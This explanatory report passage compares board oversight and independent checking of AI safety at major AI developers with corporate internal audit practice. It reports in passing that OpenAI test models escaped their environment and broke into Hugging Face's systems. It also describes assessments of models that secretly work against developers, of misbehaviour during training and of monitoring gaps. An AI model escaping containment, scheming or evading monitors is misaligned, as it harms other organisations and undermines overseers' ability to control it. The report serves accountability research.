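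Even the Trust's majority on the board is less secure than it looks. The seven co-founders jointly hold a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors outright and the other shareholders elect three. The Trust also nominates a seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. This account warrants some caution, because HeadTopics compiled it partly with AI from a CTV story and gets the founders' share of the votes slightly wrong. However, Mowshowitz also noted that one of the Trust's seats is "trickier" than the others.

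If the account is right, the founders could have a say over the tie-breaking vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq's rules would typically require independent directors there, but they exempt "controlled" companies. Anthropic counts as one because the Trust has so much power over its board. The Trust's power therefore allows a founder to help decide who holds the Trust's seventh seat.

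Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Still, trustees who learned that their directors had ignored a critical finding could remove at least some of those directors, a power that people with no stake in a company rarely have.

### OpenAI's power to halt a release

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety at both. Zico Kolter, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano joined it in September 2026. In 2024, according to Quartz, the members besides Kolter were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. It is unclear whether all three still serve.

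Among the six companies, this committee has the clearest known power to stop a release. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a model until safety concerns were resolved. When OpenAI reorganised later that year, the California Attorney General obtained a firmer commitment in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Under it, the committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even if the risk thresholds would allow the model out.

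The memorandum also provides for a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, so it could not weaken the committee just before a difficult launch without the attorney general knowing.

Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised the reorganisation, called this testimony encouraging but noted that little is public about when and why the committee intervened.

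The testimony is strong evidence that directors have delayed AI models, but in each case it describes, the company cooperated. Kolter said the committee "requested" the delays, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen if the committee wanted a three-month delay and Altman refused.

OpenAI's managers sometimes delay models too. On 28 September 2026 the company announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The committee may have been involved, but the company was reported as citing only the researchers.

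A power over releases cannot prevent harm that models cause before they are released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it deploys them, so its approval right may extend to training and internal tests. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the wording of the contract or explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security".

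### What reaches OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's leaders have to brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, as they did in 2024 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The memorandum gives Kolter more regular access by letting him attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. It also entitles him to whatever that board regularly receives, plus anything else the board is sent about safety and security. These rights are generous, but if managers do not report a failed control to the company's board, this clause does not entitle Kolter to hear about it either.

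The committee can ask for more, and Kolter's testimony suggests that it often does. But directors have to suspect a gap before they can ask about it. At the invented company, a briefing before the February release would have included the reassuring January results, and nothing in them would have prompted a director to ask whether engineers had kept training the model.

Overseeing rejected recommendations is closer to the committee's formal job. Under OpenAI's April 2025 policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for new models. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. It is unclear whether the directors receive each rejection in writing with the advisers' reasons, or only hear a summary from the leaders who made the decision.

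The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine developers, recommends removing the leadership's power to override the advisers. That would go further than ordinary internal audit, which lets managers decline auditors' recommendations. Requiring every override to be reported to the committee within a few days would be closer to the corporate model and would leave the decision with people who answer for the whole company.

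OpenAI published a second policy in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Code. According to Not For Private Gain, this narrower document does not make the advisory group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. Leaders who bypassed the advisers might therefore break the company's older policy without breaking the California law.

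The committee also needs people to examine what it receives. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are all part-time directors. They may have help that OpenAI has not disclosed. If they don't, the foundation could get help from the company, because the memorandum obliges the company to provide, free of charge, the staff, models and other resources that the foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

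OpenAI's structure creates another difficulty for auditors. The memorandum requires the company to have an Audit & Risk Committee of independent directors, and the head of internal audit would normally report to such a committee. An audit finding about safety tests might then go to the company's board, while a committee of the foundation's board has the power to halt the release. Kolter could learn of the finding by attending the company's committee meetings, but a written rule that sends every serious safety finding to both committees would be safer.

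### Nine directors on both boards

The foundation can supervise the company independently only if different people sit on the two boards. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, nine of the foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, are also directors of the company. The other two are Kolter and Christiano.

One advantage of the overlap is that nine of the foundation's directors hear about the company's problems directly. But they are also most of the people who would have to overrule the company's board, so they would be overruling themselves. When they act as company directors on anything other than safety and security, they can weigh the interests of investors. A product launch usually involves more than safety, so they may find it hard to set those interests aside when judging whether it is safe.

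The attorneys general tried to reduce this conflict. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board. California's memorandum has a similar clause. Kolter was the only such director until 9 September 2026, when OpenAI appointed Christiano, about six weeks before the deadline. Two months earlier, it had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain considers a possible conflict of interest.

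Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards. The OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment may strengthen the committee as much as its legal rights do, because he and Kolter can judge for themselves whether a hacking test was well designed, which few directors at any company could do.

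OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors for as long as it keeps a special class of shares. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its sole right to appoint them. The memorandum does not specify who can remove the foundation's own directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors often choose their fellow directors. If the foundation works that way, the nine directors who also serve the company could outvote Kolter and Christiano over who sits on the safety committee.

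### Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

It is unclear which committees, if any, the other four companies have put in charge of AI safety since they signed the Accord.

Google and xAI are overseen by the boards of their parent companies, Alphabet and SpaceX. Directors would have to divide their time between findings about AI models and other business, such as search advertising at Alphabet and rocket launches at SpaceX, so it is more important that a specific committee is responsible for reviewing those findings.

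The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* offers some evidence from before the Accord, collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits, and it urged Meta to establish a way of auditing its safety framework. At xAI, it found no procedure linking a breach of a danger threshold to the decision on whether to release a model. Directors of such a company could learn that a model had crossed the threshold and still not know what should happen next. The index does not cover Nvidia.

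For governance and accountability, the panel gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades also reflect how the companies treat whistleblowers. The panel worked from public material and a survey that xAI did not answer, so a company with a good committee could get a poor grade if it said little about the committee.

Large developers must give their boards some information, such as employees' anonymous reports under SB 53. But outsiders cannot tell from this requirement which directors oversee safety findings or how much they are told.

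At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg could replace the members of any safety committee. He controls more than half of the votes while owning less than 15% of the shares, according to Weinberg. He signed the Accord himself, so he would in effect choose the directors who check whether he keeps it. Musk may have similar influence over xAI, because SpaceX gave him shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026. Anthropic's founders also have more than half of the votes on most matters, but those votes alone are not enough to remove the directors the Trust elects.

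### Findings, repairs and refusals

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's memorandum requires managers to give directors graded findings, a list of overdue repairs or a record of declined recommendations. Each company has a partial substitute. Anthropic's directors learn when the company misses a goal on its Roadmap, and OpenAI's committee oversees the leadership's decisions to reject safety advice. Both boards may privately receive more than these documents require. For example, Anthropic may have internal auditors who send the directors a full register of findings every month, even though its policy doesn't mention one.

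OpenAI's directors have firmer power to stop a release than Anthropic's, but Anthropic's have a better public guarantee of receiving regular documents. Either company could fill the remaining gap with little effort by giving directors a page that lists the open findings by grade, their original due dates and every repair that the chief executive declined. Anthropic could attach this page to each Risk Report, and OpenAI could add it to the committee's briefing before each major release.

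In the table below, "unclear" does not mean "no". The last three rows show whether each company discloses that its board receives the item.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors who oversee safety | Whole board, with a safety and risk committee of two | Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
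| What reaches them, and when | Risk Reports every 3–6 months, usually after the decision; reports of suspected breaches every quarter | Briefings on safety tests for major releases; the chair also gets what the company's board gets | Unclear beyond what the law requires | Unclear beyond what the law requires | Unclear beyond what the law requires | Unclear |
| Can they stop a release? | Their approval is compulsory only if the case leans heavily on rivals' risks | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
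| Who can remove them? | The Trust, for directors it elects; shareholders, with founders holding 50.1% of votes, for the rest | Unclear for the foundation's directors | Alphabet's shareholders | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg controlling over half of the votes | SpaceX's shareholders, with extra votes for Musk | Shareholders |
| Graded findings | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Overdue repairs | Partly, through missed Roadmap goals | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
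| Declined recommendations | No | Partly, through oversight of rejected safety advice | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

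## How independent are AI developers' checkers compared with corporate internal auditors?

AI developers rely on their own safety staff and outside research groups to check their work. Neither is fully independent by the rules of corporate internal audit, though some outside groups won better terms during 2026. Corporate auditors also face more pressure than their rules suggest, so the comparison has to cover practice as well as rules.

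### Five tests of independence

The audit profession judges independence mainly by an auditor's working arrangements, because an honest auditor can still lose her job over an unwelcome report. In the table below, the middle column lists the IIA's rules, and the last column shows what managers at the invented company could do if those rules were absent.

| Test | The IIA's rule | What managers could do without it |
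|---|---|---|
| Who appoints, pays and removes the auditor? | The board authorises appointment and removal, and gives its views on pay | Replace the chief audit executive after the finding of 2 March |
| Who sets the scope? | The board approves the audit plan | Leave the release process out of the plan |
| What access does the auditor have? | Unrestricted access to records, staff and property | Show the auditors the January results but not the training logs |
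| Who may edit the report? | Auditors decide what to report, and managers may attach a reply | Delete the sentence about the untested version |
| Who reviews the auditor? | An independent assessor, at least every five years | Keep a weak team that never finds anything |

The rule on pay is the weakest of the five. Senior managers have to hear the board's views on the chief audit executive's pay, but they can still set the amount, and could reward the executive for reporting few problems that year.

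The test on editing is harder to apply to outside assessors because they often write for the public as well as the board. A developer may have a good reason to keep the details of a security flaw out of a public report, but that reason doesn't apply to its directors, who must keep the company's secrets. An agreement that lets the company black out half of the public version could still serve the board well, provided the directors receive the full text.

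### How corporate auditors fare

Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 chief audit executives in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), published by the IIA's research foundation. In the survey, 55% said they had been directed at least once to omit or change an important finding, 49% had been directed to stay out of a high-risk area, and 32% had been directed to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone else.

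These figures cover whole careers, so they don't mean that managers tamper with half of all audit reports. They also don't show how many auditors gave in, and some of the changes may have been justified. Still, the respondents led their teams and would normally have had direct access to the board, so they had much more protection than a junior safety researcher at an AI company.

Reporting to directors instead of managers may not make internal auditors franker. Carolyn Norman, Anna Rose and Jacob Rose tested this in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (2010), an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. When the risk of fraud was high, auditors who were to report to the board's audit committee rated it lower than those who were to report to management. They also saw more personal threat in giving the committee bad news. This may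 be because a warning to directors embarrasses executives, who can still make the auditor's working life unpleasant.

The auditors in the experiment judged a hypothetical case, and one experiment can't settle how real audit teams behave. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a reporting line to the board is enough to make checkers independent. If the invented company told its safety testers to report to the board while the vice-president for research still decided their promotions, the board might hear less than before.

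Independent auditors also need to be competent. For *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016), Lawrence Abbott and colleagues surveyed the heads of internal audit at 189 large American companies and found that internal audit was linked to better financial reporting only where the team was both competent and independent. This is a correlation in accounting, but independence would probably also do little at an AI developer if the auditors couldn't follow the technical work.

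### What twelve safety frameworks promise

Few AI developers give internal auditors any role in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the practice, 50% that it describes the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% that it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

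Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere. (One passage gives the number as nine but names only these seven.) Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's general governance procedures, which include independent internal audit. Anthropic scored 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10% each.

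A company can score zero here and still have internal auditors. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia are large listed companies with audit teams for their accounts and other ordinary controls, but they don't commit in their frameworks to having those teams, or any like them, examine AI safety. That kind of gap may be easier to close, since such a company already has a chief audit executive who knows the directors, and mainly needs to hire people who understand models.

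Developers scored somewhat better on outside audit. Anthropic received 75% and OpenAI 50%, though Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received only 10%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, received the highest score, 90%, for promising yearly outside audits of its compliance. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, but an internal auditor who had helped design a control would have to let someone else assess it for at least the first year.

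In 2025, all twelve companies scored 0% on whether they promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

The scores measure documents, so a company with good auditors would score badly if its framework was short, and a company that made detailed promises would score well even if it broke them. The scores are also out of date, as Anthropic's is based on a May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that the company has since replaced.

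### The developers' own reviewers

Anthropic doesn't specify in its policy who carries out its regular internal reviews, or how often. The reviewers could be an audit team that reports directly to the board, or colleagues of the people who wrote the risk assessments.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could not lead such a review independently, because the review would mostly examine the officer's own work. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having this role, while nine of the twelve companies scored zero. But they couldn't tell whether the officer makes the decisions or challenges them, and the three lines model assigns those jobs to different people.

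OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group comes closer to a proper second line. Stelling and colleagues scored it 90% as an advisory committee but only 50% for its power to challenge management, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. Even with more power, it would still be part of the process that an internal auditor has to check.

Safety staff are also easier to remove than a chief audit executive. Managers need the directors' agreement before they can dismiss a chief audit executive, which gives the directors a chance to ask whether the stated grounds are the real ones. Ordinary employees have no such protection. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with an outside group. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators. The company may have had good grounds, but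 colleagues who watched these dismissals may now hesitate to help an outside assessor.

Anthropic's yearly outside reviewers examine whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy, which limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The invented company had promised in its framework to test the released version, so such a reviewer could discover that nobody had done so. But if the company had run a worthless test on the right version, the reviewer would have had to report that it had kept its promise. A yearly check of this kind is cheap and worth having, but directors can't learn from it whether the safeguards work.

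### Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has stricter rules for outsiders who review its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic. The rule about shared homes is relevant because many AI safety researchers live in the same few cities and know each other well.

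The rules have gaps, however. Anthropic's example of a team it should not choose is one whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. A group that earned 90% of its income from such work could argue that it qualifies. The rules also set no cooling-off period, so a reviewer could take a job at Anthropic within days of finishing a report. After Anthropic lists its shares, it will also have to decide whether an index fund in a reviewer's pension counts as a financial interest.

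The appointment of reviewers is the strongest part of the arrangement. Anthropic must consult its board about the choice of reviewers and get the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the executives whose judgement is under review can't pick a lenient reviewer on their own. The Trust has no such say over who carries out the yearly check of procedure. Its approval also covers only the selection of reviewers, and the policy doesn't stop the company from proposing a more lenient one next time, although the trustees could refuse.

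The reviewers receive a nearly complete report. Anthropic may remove material from their copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive or might leak. The reviewers must keep confidential information private, but otherwise they may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also assess the company's redactions of the public version and whether any hide something that matters to their disagreements. Stelling and colleagues would have scored these terms above zero on non-interference.

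Anthropic's reviewers have much less access than corporate internal auditors. They assess a report written by Anthropic's staff, and the company expects to spend "some time" answering their questions. They have no guaranteed right to interview engineers or search the training logs. If the invented company's report described the January tests accurately but left out the later training, a reviewer would learn of the mismatch only if she thought to ask which version customers were using, whereas an internal auditor could look it up.

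Unless the Trust asks for one, a full outside review is also compulsory only when two conditions are met. The first is that the report covers a model that Anthropic itself considers able to automate its AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress. The second is that the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide alone that the second condition is met. Anthropic describes the whole practice as an experiment and is working towards making it routine.

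### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has given outsiders deeper access to its work but keeps more control over what they examine and publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded" assessors, whose staff will work inside the company.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports |
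| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Unclear | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Models during training, to find and correct faults | Unclear | Lessons as the work goes on |

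Goodfire is the hardest of the four to regard as an auditor. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and it will help them improve their models. This work is useful, but a group that helps correct a training run shouldn't afterwards assure the board that the run was sound. The Information reported that OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, which thezvi counts in its favour.

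Apollo has a milder form of the same problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its earlier work with OpenAI stress-testing training meant to stop models from scheming. Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming. Testing someone else's method compromises an assessor less than designing it would, and the experience should help Apollo know where to look.

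**Appointment and pay.** OpenAI chose the four groups, and it must also approve each person Transluce sends to work on site. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company with valuable secrets would want to. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. METR has also traditionally declined payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free access to models. It is unclear what Apollo and Goodfire receive. Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but an unpaid assessor still needs the company to invite it back. Transluce and OpenAI already intend to hold a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

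OpenAI and each outside group agree on the scope of an assessment in advance. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". The assessment covers one training run, within which METR can set its own priorities. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two agreeing on what it will cover. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported gaps in that monitoring, which OpenAI says it has since widened.

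Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a board, this is probably the most serious omission. The invented company had exactly this kind of failure, and four excellent studies of model behavior could all have missed it.

OpenAI gives outside groups access to some of the resources that its own researchers use, including source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and the records of its monitoring systems. What each group receives depends on its task. Apollo's access covers agreed claims and particular models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has promised not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. Transluce may ask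 for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer with concerns therefore couldn't discuss them with Apollo without OpenAI finding out, and many would presumably stay silent. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer at a hypothetical company with the same rules told an assessor that training had continued after the safety tests. If the company declined to confirm this, the assessor would have to find the training log or report only that the company had declined.

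**Editing.** Apollo and Transluce write their own conclusions. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo's terms bar redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. Both groups can explain how redactions affected their work. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will examine at least one. The Hugging Face break-in involved models under test, so this restriction could keep the most important results from the public.

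These terms improve on earlier ones. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of it. For the monitoring review, METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Assessors have much more leverage if they can disclose that the company removed their main evidence.

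Transluce's best terms concern the board. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted report. Transluce can also take a dispute over access or redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or directly to the committee if the first route isn't enough. This closely resembles a chief audit executive's right to reach the directors, and it matters more for board oversight than most of the limits on publication. It is unclear whether the other three groups have the same right.

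### The promise of "employee-like access"

Many safety researchers complained that the programme falls well short of what Sam Altman had promised. In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face break-in became public, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two seem to be allowed real conversations with employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, recalled that in the week he left,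 outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access, according to thezvi.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, added that OpenAI dictates different terms to each group. It also noted that earlier investigators had received little time. The three researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site in all, and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's four months are a large improvement on that.

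OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

The critics are right that the promise has not been kept. Transluce itself writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and Apollo now calls its own pilot a step towards that. In its reply, OpenAI explains why it started small but doesn't claim that the promise has been kept.

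OpenAI has some reason to limit assessors' access to Slack, where messages can include medical leave, customers' secrets and unannounced deals, none of which an assessor needs. But it could let assessors search the channels where staff discuss training and testing. At the invented company, the testers didn't know that training had resumed, but the engineers who resumed it had probably mentioned it to each other dozens of times. Restricting interviews to approved employees is harder to justify, because they are unlikely to include the person with the complaint.

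OpenAI also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the Accord. That is plausible, since the signatories promised independent assessment of their controls but set no level of access. A company can satisfy the Accord with far less than Altman promised. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published a week before the Accord, recommended more, including continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for escalating disputes. It also recommended that assessors cover alignment, which is most of OpenAI's first phase, as well as the monitoring of AI agents inside the company and the limits on what those agents are permitted to do.

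### In-house, shared or outsourced?

A developer that wanted a real internal audit function could hire its own auditors, pay an outside firm to do all the work, or split the work between a small permanent team and outside specialists, which the profession calls co-sourcing. The IIA permits all three, but the board remains responsible for overseeing the work, whoever does it.

In-house auditors know the company best. They hear about new training runs informally, can return to a finding every week, and don't need a new agreement for each question. Reuters has reported that developers worry outside evaluators will leak secrets to rivals. That worry is smaller with employees. But in-house auditors depend on one employer, often for shares as well as salary. An auditor at an AI company about to go public could lose a lot of money if her report delayed a launch, so a careful board would pay its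 auditors mostly in cash.

Outside firms don't rely on the people they check for promotion, and those that work for several developers can compare them. METR, for example, has seen both Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's systems, and may notice that one company has skipped a precaution the other treats as standard. But a firm that depends on fees from its clients has a reason to please them. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company's collapse in 2001, also did much of Enron's internal audit. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other services. Congress responded by forbidding accounting firms to do internal audit for listed companies whose accounts they audit.

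That history suggests that AI developers shouldn't hire the same group both to help with internal audit and to vouch for them publicly as an outside assessor. They will be tempted to, because so few groups are qualified.

Sharing the work suits skills that an audit team needs only occasionally. The sample plan by Gomez and colleagues set aside 100 days for an audit of hacking tests. A full-time specialist works about 220 days a year, so that audit would take less than half of her time, and her skills might fade before the next one. The company could instead hire specialists for those 100 days and keep permanent staff to track repairs, which requires someone who is still there months later to follow up on deadlines.

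For most developers, a shared arrangement is probably best, as long as the board appoints the chief audit executive as a permanent employee and approves the outside specialists' contract. If the vice-president for research signed that contract, the specialists would effectively work for her.

### How much assurance can an audit give?

Directors who hear that an outside group has "audited" a model need to know how much the group took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this explicit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its security and decision-making. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company.

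They describe the first level as the best existing practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI developers. The most advanced companies should soon reach the second level, which requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a company-wide view of risk. Levels three and four aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

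OpenAI's new assessors do not fit neatly on this scale. They will see far more than the public, as the second level requires, but each looks at only one part of the company's work, and nobody is assigned to combine their findings. A board could commission that work itself. At Anthropic, a reviewer of a full Risk Report has a company-wide view but relies more on the company's own account.

The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserved when the auditors finished it. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to attach to each conclusion the conditions it depends on, and want the conclusion to expire automatically when one of those conditions fails. If the January test report at the invented company had been marked as valid only for the version tested, and the release system had cancelled it when training resumed, the engineers could not have used it in February, even if no auditor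 had noticed the version numbers.

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues goes furthest on the tests of appointment and pay. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between audit work and the industry, in either direction. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already include both measures. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, a problem they treat as urgent but unsolved.

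Hardly anyone yet reviews the work of AI assessors. A corporate internal audit team must undergo an outside assessment every five years, and a government-backed board inspects the firms that audit listed companies' accounts. AI assessors so far have a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its work. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their organisations would gain work if audits became routine, but they would also be among the first that such a body inspected.

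## Have safety warnings inside AI developers reached their boards?

Some warnings have reached boards, but others seem to have stopped with executives. In one case at Anthropic, nobody in the company knew for about seven months that there was anything to report. The public evidence consists of a few internal documents seen by reporters, companies' own accounts, and accusations by California that no court has tested. Most of it concerns OpenAI. Much less is public about warnings at Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, perhaps only because fewer people there have spoken to reporters.

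### OpenAI's board before November 2023

Helen Toner was one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked.

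Other accounts from that time are about whether colleagues could trust Altman. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he allegedly misled one director into believing that another, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner off the board. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, reportedly compiled 20 examples of times he believed Altman had misled executives.

Bret Taylor, who became chair after the attempt to remove Altman failed, replied to Toner that an outside law firm had reviewed the events. The firm found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, so the review may have missed some of it. Toner and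 the reviewers could both be right, because directors can receive wrong information about safety and still dismiss a chief executive mainly for other reasons.

If Toner's account is accurate, the directors lacked information that an internal audit team could have supplied. Auditors would have listed the safety processes that OpenAI said it had, checked whether staff followed each one, and reported any that staff did not follow. The directors could then have compared these findings with what Altman told them.

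The directors might have lost even with a list of overdue safety fixes. They already thought they knew enough to dismiss Altman, and 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Such a list would have been easier to show to employees and investors than a loss of trust, but many of them also had a lot of money at stake in the company's success.

### Security concerns that did reach directors

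The same board did hear about one serious security failure. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* (2024) reports that executives told the staff and the board that April but did not inform the public or the FBI. The executives reportedly believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. In a statement to Jackson, reported in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024), OpenAI confirmed that it had told the board and said it had fixed the underlying fault.

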